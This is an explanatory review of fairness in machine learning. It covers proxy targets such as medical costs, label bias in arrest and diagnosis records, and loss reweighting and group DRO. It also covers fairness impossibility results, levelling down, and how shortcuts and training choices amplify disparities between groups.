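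Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tried to detect a poor target from a small sample. Their tool estimates how many examples a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. They reason that if a target is sound, the network should need about the same number of examples for the Black patients marked as high-risk by that target as for the White patients. With 1,024 patients, the estimates for the two groups differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total costs. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

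The tool therefore picked the target that Obermeyer and colleagues had already recommended. The tool's value for new problems is less certain. Two groups of patients can look alike in the data even if the target is a poor measure of need for both, and a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

### When more predictors make decisions worse

Developers usually give a model as much information as they can, since training tends to ignore whatever doesn't help. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the target is a proxy, an added predictor can make the model better at predicting the proxy and worse at predicting the outcome it stands in for.

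The main example is crime. Suppose the police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily policed area and one in ten in a lightly policed area. Two people, one from each area, were each arrested four times last year. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of ten offences a year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 4 | 4 |
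| Likely offences last year | 20 | 40 |
| Expected offences next year | 15 | 25 |
| Expected arrests next year | 3 | 2.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If the developer adds neighbourhood as an input, the model predicts arrests more accurately. But it then rates the first person as the greater risk, although the second is likely to commit ten more offences.

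Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for leaving out a predictor *Z*. Let *X* be the other predictors, *Y* the true outcome and *Y′* the proxy. Leaving out *Z* reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if, on average:

Cov(Z, Y | X) and Cov(Z, Y′ | X) have opposite signs

In words, among people who are alike in every other recorded way, a higher *Z* goes with more of the proxy and less of the true outcome, or the reverse. The result also holds if *Z* is unrelated to the true outcome among these people. It assumes that the model's prediction rises or falls in a straight line with *Z*. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error, the usual advice is correct and more information generally helps.

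The developer can use the records to calculate how *Z* relates to the proxy, but usually has to make an assumption about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county. Nobody knows how many of these people went on to offend, so the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, but worse predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to. It isn't possible to tell which assumption is right from the arrest records alone.

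Their health example doesn't depend on simulated outcomes in this way, because the synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data includes both costs and illnesses. They trained two models to predict costs. The larger one used 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. They checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

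The comparison removes 22 predictors at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Race may have contributed, because a model given patients' race can learn directly that Black patients cost less. The commercial algorithm was not given race, so dropping predictors might have helped it less.

When the target is better, leaving race out of a model can do harm. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes using data from a national health survey that included blood tests. They assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Without race and ethnicity, their model estimated a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, but the true rate for Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them.

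### Missing diagnoses

A doctor's diagnosis is an imperfect stand-in for disease because it depends on seeing a doctor, and Black Americans tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White Americans with similar health. In an example from the same survey, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, then compared its scores with a measure that also counted positive blood tests. The model underestimated the risk for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. It had information on race and ethnicity, so leaving those out cannot explain the differences between groups.

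Most hospital datasets don't include a test result for every patient. Developers often record untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for the rest. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study when this practice creates a gap between groups. They use "undertesting" only for cases where doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, because a difference in overall testing rates could reflect a real difference in risk.

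Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease, and doctors test 90 of the sick patients in A but only 60 of those in B. The records show rates of 9% and 6%, though the true rate is 10% in both. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, will learn to give B lower scores. If nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, the model will give both an average risk of 7.5%, which is too low by the same amount for each.

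Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for how well a model ranks patients by risk. Undertesting creates no gap in ranking if the groups have the same features and the same relationship between features and disease. In simulations where the groups' features differed, undertesting the higher-risk group produced a growing gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases, because it had few of them.

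They also simulated diseases whose signs differ between groups, as those of heart attacks can between women and men. The gap grew as the signs became less alike. If doctors look mainly for the signs typical of men, they will miss women at high risk as well as those at low risk, and the model will learn to rank patients' risk in the wrong order.

These results apply only to ranking. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed score could still miss more people in an undertested group, even if the model ranks them correctly.

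Chang and colleagues also looked for differences in testing in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC-III hospital records. Across about 418,000 admissions, Black patients were less likely than White patients to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it doesn't prove undertesting. But a developer who treats "not tested" as "healthy" could still build the difference into a model.

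### Arrests as a record of crime

A crime may not lead to an arrest because nobody reported it or because no police officer was nearby. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that American police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black people. Evidence for this has to come from outside police records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of drug deliveries in Seattle, which used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was making them. The concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for White people doing the same thing. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding.

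These studies concern minor or hidden offences, for which the police have a lot of discretion. The difference could be smaller for crimes that victims usually report, so the bias of a model trained on arrests may depend on the kind of crime.

### Adverts delivered at the lowest cost

In advertising, a disparity can appear even if the records are accurate. An employer who advertises a job online usually wants to reach qualified people. The advertising platform can't directly measure whether it has reached them, so its software is designed to get as many views or clicks as possible for the money.

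Suppose 1,000 views cost $5 if the viewers are men and $8 if they are women, because shops compete to advertise to women. With a budget of $1,000, the software gets the most views by showing the advert only to men, which buys 200,000 views. If it had to split the views equally between men and women, it could buy only about 154,000. Optimising for clicks might not help. If 1.5% of men and 2% of women click on the advert, a click from a man costs 33 cents and a click from a woman costs 40 cents, so the software would still show the advert to men, although women are more interested. In practice, prices change as the software buys more views, so it would probably show the advert to some women too.

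Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a study of an advert for careers in science and technology. The advertiser intended it to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it, because young women are in demand as an audience and cost more to reach. To fix this, the advertiser would have to change what the software optimises, for example by requiring a minimum number of views in each group, because more accurate predictions of clicks or prices would not close the gap.

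### Choosing among defensible targets

Developers often have several reasonable targets to choose from. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire good salespeople and could predict their annual sales, how well they work with colleagues or how much customers enjoy dealing with them. Even a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

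The definition of default can greatly change the measured gap between groups. Suppose 5% of borrowers in group A and 15% in group B miss at least one payment, because incomes in B are less regular, but most of these borrowers soon catch up. Only 4% in A and 5% in B miss three in a row. The groups' default rates differ by ten percentage points if one missed payment counts as a default, but by only one point if it takes three in a row. A lender that loses money only when borrowers miss three in a row has a good reason to use the second definition.

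Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested combinations of targets on the synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained separate models for total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, then ranked patients by a weighted average of the three predictions:

Score = a × total costs + b × avoidable costs + c × chronic conditions, where a + b + c = 1

A search for the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3% gave 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The resulting group still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome. But these weights are so close to using chronic conditions alone that most of the benefit must have come from that target rather than from the averaging.

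They also compared this freedom with the freedom to choose between models that predict one target almost equally well. Switching between such models could change the decision for only about 1–2% of the cases they counted, while changing the weights on the targets could change it for nearly 5%. A developer looking for a fairer model may therefore gain more from reconsidering the target than from training many versions of the same model.

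This freedom makes some decisions look arbitrary, since a patient could lose a place because of a choice that might reasonably have gone the other way. But when the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients whatever the weights. The hospital can defend those decisions more easily, and it could ask doctors to review the rest more closely.

### When the goal is unmeasured or disputed

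Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix biases of this kind by changing only the target. One objection is that their hospital was unusual in having good records of illness. For example, nobody has a comparable record of crimes that the police never discovered.

Developers can still partly test a proxy. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and checking how well its scores predict other proxies, as the hospital study did with costs and chronic conditions. Agreement between proxies is reassuring only if they have different faults. A patient who avoids doctors will have low costs and few recorded diagnoses, so both measures would miss that patient. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, for example by giving blood tests to a few hundred patients. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show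 whether the proxy works equally well in each group.

Guerdan and colleagues also describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that other researchers devised for child welfare services. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A model that predicted medical costs perfectly would still underestimate the needs of sick people who receive little care. Perfectly predicting chronic conditions instead would avoid much of that problem, but it would not show whom the programme could help.

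Past decisions make that last quantity especially hard to measure. If the programme works, its patients have fewer emergencies, so a model trained on their records may rate similar people as low-risk. A bank has a related problem because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If it has rejected most applicants from one group, it has little evidence about how many of them would have repaid.

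Sometimes people disagree about the goal. Predicting costs was defensible in one respect, because the programmes were partly meant to save money, and an industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable costs would be a better target even for a hospital that cares only about money. That argument rests on evidence about what the programmes do. If a hospital has to choose between saving money and helping the sickest patients, data can show whom each target would select, but the hospital must still decide which aim matters more. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they use people's ratings as a proxy for good answers, since the raters may not agree on what a good answer is.

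## How can the loss function favour the larger group?

Even with a good target, a model can serve a small group badly because of how training adds up errors. Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. If group *g* supplies *n_g* of the *n* examples, the average is also a weighted sum over groups:

Average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss on each example = Σ (n_g / n) × average loss in group g

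Each group's weight in the overall average loss is its share of the data. If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, lowering A's average loss by 0.01 reduces the overall loss as much as lowering B's by 0.09.

### One prediction for two groups

Suppose everyone in group A has outcome 0 and everyone in group B has outcome 1. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it has to predict the same number *c* for everybody. With squared errors, the average loss is:

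0.9 × c² + 0.1 × (1 − c)²

This is smallest at c = 0.1, where the loss is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. A developer can reach a different compromise in several ways.

Reweighting multiplies each person's loss by a chosen number, often one divided by their group's share of the data, so that both groups count equally. Adding synthetic examples of the smaller group has a similar effect on the total loss. In this example, weighting the two groups equally gives c = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for each group.

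Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. Like equal weighting, it gives c = 0.5 here, but the two methods give different results if one group is harder to predict. Suppose B's outcomes vary around 1 with a variance of 0.2. Equal weighting still gives c = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 for A and 0.45 for B. Group DRO gives c = 0.6, where both losses are 0.36.

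A fairness penalty adds the gap between the groups to the loss:

Total = average loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the gap matters. If the gap is the difference between the groups' losses, the best prediction in the original example is c = 0.1 + λ, up to c = 0.5, where the losses are equal. A fairness constraint works similarly, but the developer sets a maximum gap and training minimises the average loss within that limit.

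| What training minimises | *c* | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average loss + 0.2 × gap | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Worse group's loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Group size matters when the model has to compromise between the groups, either because it is too simple to fit both or because it lacks the information to separate them. If it had a feature that identified the groups, it could predict 0 for A and 1 for B and make no errors, however the groups were weighted.

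### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train neural networks with group DRO:

1. Start with a weight for each group, such as 0.5 for each of two groups.
2. Draw a training example and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
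4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Repeat with another example.

With losses of 0.01 and 0.81 and a step size of 1, one update for each group changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.31 and 0.69. Real step sizes are usually much smaller, so the weights shift gradually towards the group with the higher loss. Training with this method took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

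The researchers tested it on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether someone is blond, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

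| Dataset | Average loss | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting made performance on MultiNLI slightly worse, apparently because the model fit one rare group at the expense of others.

These results depended on strong regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues used standard settings and trained the networks until they fit nearly all their training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either objective. The networks made errors on new images but were almost perfect on every group's training images, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. Waterbirds was a partial exception, where worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with average loss and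 76.9% with group DRO.

Much stronger weight decay kept the networks from fitting every training example. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds then rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with average loss. The networks now had to make some errors, and with average loss they made them mostly on the smallest groups. So the same regularisation can help or harm a small group, depending on the loss function.

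A model's training loss on a small group also tends to understate its loss on new data from that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. A group of 56 images gets an extra C/7.5, while a group of 2,500 gets C/50. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

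### Why reweighting can fade

Large networks usually have many more adjustable weights than training examples, so they can often fit every example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested reweighting in such networks. They trained one to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other.

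Early in training, the weighting changed how many test photographs the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weighting no longer had a clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test photograph's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out some differences, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

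A loss of almost zero is still almost zero when multiplied by 256. The effect can be explained more exactly for simple linear classifiers. Once such a classifier separates the two classes, training can keep lowering the usual loss by making the classifier's weights larger. As it does, the boundary gradually approaches the one with the widest margin on each side. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how much each one counts in the loss.

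*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to very wide neural networks and to methods that change the weights during training, including group DRO. It proves that these methods produce nearly the same model as minimizing average loss if training continues until the model fits all the training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading effect in new experiments.

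Weight decay restores some of the effect because it penalises large network weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the influence of a group's weight therefore depends on how much weight decay the developer uses, and that there is no obvious rule for choosing the right combination.

The effect of reweighting should last longer in models that never fit all their data. Sagawa and colleagues give generative models as an example, which may help explain why OpenAI's reweighting did change the pictures that DALL·E 2 produced.

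### Retraining the last layer and changing the threshold

A network may learn the right features but combine them badly. *HSFM* (2026) argues that this often explains poor results for the worst-performing group, so it adjusts only the final part of the network, which turns features into a prediction. This can take much less computation than retraining the whole network.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared several ways of fitting a new last layer to a fixed ResNet-50. Fitting it to data with equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. Fitting it with group DRO gave 65.4% and 75.7%. These figures are lower than those in earlier papers, but they aren't directly comparable because the study used a deliberately simple training setup and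 a different test set.

Their main experiment used models that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. The shared threshold had the same problem as average loss, because good results on the larger groups offset poor results on the small one.

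Giving each group its own threshold closed most of this gap without retraining. The choice of training method changed the worst group's result by up to 35.8 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. However, a set can include the correct label just by listing both "waterbird" and "landbird", which is of little use. Robust training still had some value because it tended to produce smaller sets for the worst group.

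All these methods need enough examples from the small groups to choose good settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several of them with only two validation examples for each minority group. In a test on smiling faces, group DRO raised the average of the groups' accuracies from 51.3% to 56.3%, and the results were unstable. The paper's likely explanation is that two examples are too few to choose between models.

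### Conflicting fairness measures

A developer who adds a fairness penalty has to choose which gap between groups to penalise, and this choice changes what the model learns. The most common fairness measures conflict when groups have different base rates.

Suppose a bank's score has only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.8. The score is calibrated, so in both groups 80% of people who score 0.8 repay, and 20% of people who score 0.2 do.

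| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 |
| Score 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 would repay | 200, of whom 160 would repay |
| Score 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 would repay | 800, of whom 160 would repay |
| True positive rate | 80% (400/500) | 50% (160/320) |
| False positive rate | 20% (100/500) | 5.9% (40/680) |

The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. Reliable borrowers in group B are much less likely to be approved than those in group A, although the score means the same thing in both groups.

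Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how these quantities are connected:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

Here *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the share of approved people who repay. If the bank raised B's true positive rate to 80% while keeping B's PPV at 80%, B's false positive rate would be 9.4%, still less than half of A's. If the base rates differ and the PPVs are equal, the bank can't make both error rates equal across the groups unless it approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay.

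Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. Let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate:

p = (1 − p) × x + p × y

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all these conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to both human judges and algorithms.

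The two papers addressed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that people rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both claims were accurate. In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the tool could not have satisfied both sides without predicting far better than it did. But part of the difference in recorded rates may come from policing.

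Calibration isn't enough to make decisions fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows how someone could discriminate while keeping a score calibrated, by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same score. The bank, for example, could give everyone in group B a score of 0.32. The score would still be calibrated, but no one in B would get a loan.

Equal error rates can also lead to bad decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues return to their diabetes model, this time including race and ethnicity. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%, they miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To make both rates 0.7%, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have unnecessary tests, and some Asian patients would go without tests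 likely to benefit them.

The impossibility results treat base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) constructs examples in which giving two groups different incentives makes them comply with a rule at the same rate, so that the usual fairness measures no longer conflict. In one example, though, this works only by discouraging compliance until it falls to 16% in both groups.

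### Levelling down

Making the better-served group worse off in order to close a gap is called levelling down. The penalty formula shows how it can happen. As long as group B has the higher loss, the total in the first example is:

Total = (0.9 − λ) × loss for A + (0.1 + λ) × loss for B

If λ is below 0.9, the penalty works like reweighting. Above 0.9, A's loss has a negative weight, so making the model worse for A lowers the total loss, even if the model gets no better for B.

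Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, found a related inefficiency in models trained on three samples of American employment data. When they penalised violations of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions, the resulting models could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. Their alternative minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, with no negative weights, and searches for the weights that score best on the chosen fairness measure.

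The problem can be worse in large networks. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA and averaged the results over 13 attributes. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women, but usually more for the group with the higher accuracy, so the gap narrowed. The networks already fit their training images almost perfectly, so a penalty had almost no gap to correct in the training data. The methods seem to have reduced the gap on new images by making the networks worse in general, which can shrink the gap because a network that guesses at random has none.

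Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating extra images for whichever group the model was least accurate for on images held out from training. With 10,000 real training images and two groups, this raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 85.68% to 85.93%, but also widened the equal opportunity gap from 23.18 to 25.00 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was more accurate for the group it served worst.

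Results from medical records are similar but less uniform. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tried fairness penalties in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. Penalising differences in predictions between groups nearly always made the model worse within each group. One exception was a model predicting hospital readmission. Penalising differences in the whole distribution of predictions across racial and ethnic groups raised its AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but this gain is uncertain because the test set probably contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues caution that a constraint might worsen the models less than the penalties they used.

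*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains the ethical objection with an imaginary test for lung cancer risk that misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Developers could first flag more Black patients as high-risk, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this would leave some white patients' cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

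Fairness software can take this second step automatically. It usually searches for the most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint, which often means changing the least certain decisions in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both narrowed gaps by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. These cases are milder than those in computer vision, because the disadvantaged group did benefit.

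In online advertising, a settlement with the US Department of Justice requires Meta to make the audience for each housing advert more closely resemble the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) ran the same adverts with and without Meta's system for doing this, in 36 pairs. Without the system, the racial mix of the audience differed from the estimated eligible mix by more than 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the difference was always below 10%. But the adverts cost more to show with the system, so the same budget bought fewer views, and making the shares more equal might not give any group more opportunities.

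### Alternatives to closing the gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. *OxonFair* (2024) provides software for this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the goal of equality but adds a minimum for each group, so the better-off group cannot fall below its baseline. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about harms, where capping each group's level stops a method from closing the gap by increasing harm to the group that had less.

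Another option is to help the worst-off group directly. In a model of decisions such as lending, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that giving more weight to this aim never lowers any group's acceptance rate before deployment, whereas giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's rate.

These alternatives have problems too. A cancer test can find every case by flagging everyone, so a minimum detection rate needs some limit on false alarms. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that developers must also decide what the minimum applies to. A rule could raise accuracy for the worst group but reduce how much that group benefits, for example by preventing many harmless errors while causing a few serious ones.

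*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes needless levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. If a hospital programme has only 100 places, giving ten more to group B means taking ten from group A. The objection to levelling down is much stronger when the hospital could have helped B without taking anything from A.

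## Which algorithmic choices shift results between groups when the data and the objective stay the same?

With the same records, target and loss function, many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. The model's size, the training procedure and later compression affect which set a developer gets. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”*, disputes the common belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, and argues that some designs are better than others.

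### Why models learn shortcuts

A shortcut is an easy cue that usually appears with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as the water behind a waterbird. A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors on the people or pictures where the shortcut fails.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a shortcut beats the real cue in a simple linear model. The real cue always matches the label and has strength β_c, meaning the size of its signal in the input. The shortcut has strength β_s and matches the label in a share α of the examples. The model favours the shortcut if:

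β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Suppose the shortcut is twice as strong as the real cue (2 against 1) and matches the label for 95% of people. At the start of training, the weight on the shortcut then grows 2 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 1.8, times as fast as the weight on the real cue. For someone in the other 5%, the real cue adds 1 × 1 towards the right answer, while the shortcut adds 1.8 × 2, or 3.6, towards the wrong one. The two weights would grow equally fast if the shortcut matched the label for only 75% of people.

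Longer training would eventually correct these errors, because the real cue in this example is never wrong. But progress is slow once the model classifies 95% of people correctly, because their losses are already small and so the weight updates are small too.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that something similar happens in a small neural network. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, so neither feature is useful alone. A third feature agrees with the answer in most examples.

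The network learns the third feature, the shortcut, first and exponentially fast. It then fits the majority so well that learning slows and the real rule stays suppressed. As the number of features grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, even with enough data to learn the real rule without the shortcut. The proof assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero. When that share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

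A network may also learn a harder cue without using it much. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained networks to distinguish images of a handwritten 0 joined to a car from images of a 1 joined to a truck. Either half was enough to classify every image correctly, but the networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Neither larger networks nor regularisation helped. The paper reports that the networks do respond to the vehicles when it isolates the strongest components of what they have learned. If so, developers could sometimes recover the harder cue without retraining the whole network.

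The amount of data also affects which cue a model uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

Total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

*N* is the number of examples, and a rule needs more extra bits if it predicts the labels badly. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.1. The background rule needs fewer bits in total for 1,000 examples (400 against 1,100), but the shape rule needs fewer once there are more than 4,500.

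More data can also make things worse. A third rule might combine the bird's shape with small details that reveal where each photograph was taken. If this rule takes 10,000 bits to describe but needs no extra bits per example, it becomes the rule with the fewest total bits at 90,000 examples, and it could fail on photographs from a new place. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits with an easy cue (colour) and a hard one (watermarks that differed between sources). As they added data, the networks switched cues in the way the theory predicted.

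### What makes a model amplify a disparity

Shortcuts are one cause of amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of students who are learning English, measures it as:

Amplification = gap in the model's decisions − gap in the data

In each group, the model's rate of positive decisions differs from the true rate by the false positives minus the false negatives. If FP and FN are these errors as shares of everyone in the group, then:

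Amplification = (FP_A − FN_A) − (FP_B − FN_B)

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans. In group A, the bank wrongly approves 5% of people and wrongly rejects 2%. In group B, it wrongly approves 1% and wrongly rejects 6%. It therefore approves 63% of A and 35% of B, a gap of 28 points, compared with 20 points in repayment. *BRIDGE the Gap* predicts the same pattern in scoring, with too many high scores for fluent speakers and too few for language learners, because learners have less influence on the average loss.

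A threshold can widen a gap between groups even when the scores are accurate. If the model can distinguish applicants only by group, its best estimates are 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B, which matches the 20-point gap exactly. But a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 will approve all of A and none of B, a gap of 100 points.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied one choice at a time to see what affects amplification. They randomly split the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 into a positive half and a negative half, and made two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion was easy to detect, so a network could use it as a shortcut for telling positive from negative.

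Amplification was lowest in networks of medium capacity. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks have to rely on the easiest cue, while large ones can extract both cues and use the group to become more confident. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore get more amplification than necessary.

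Amplification depended heavily on training time. It was strongest early on, when the networks were accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern and very inaccurate on the rest. It declined as they learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly whenever the training schedule reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training reduced the gap instead. Stopping early is therefore riskiest when a person's group is easier to recognise than the outcome. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also warns that early stopping affects some parts of the data more than others.

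Each comparison changed only one setting, so the differences between networks are bias introduced by that setting. The differences might not be the same size for groups of people, because many human characteristics are harder to recognise than inversion, which a network trained to detect it identified with 96% accuracy.

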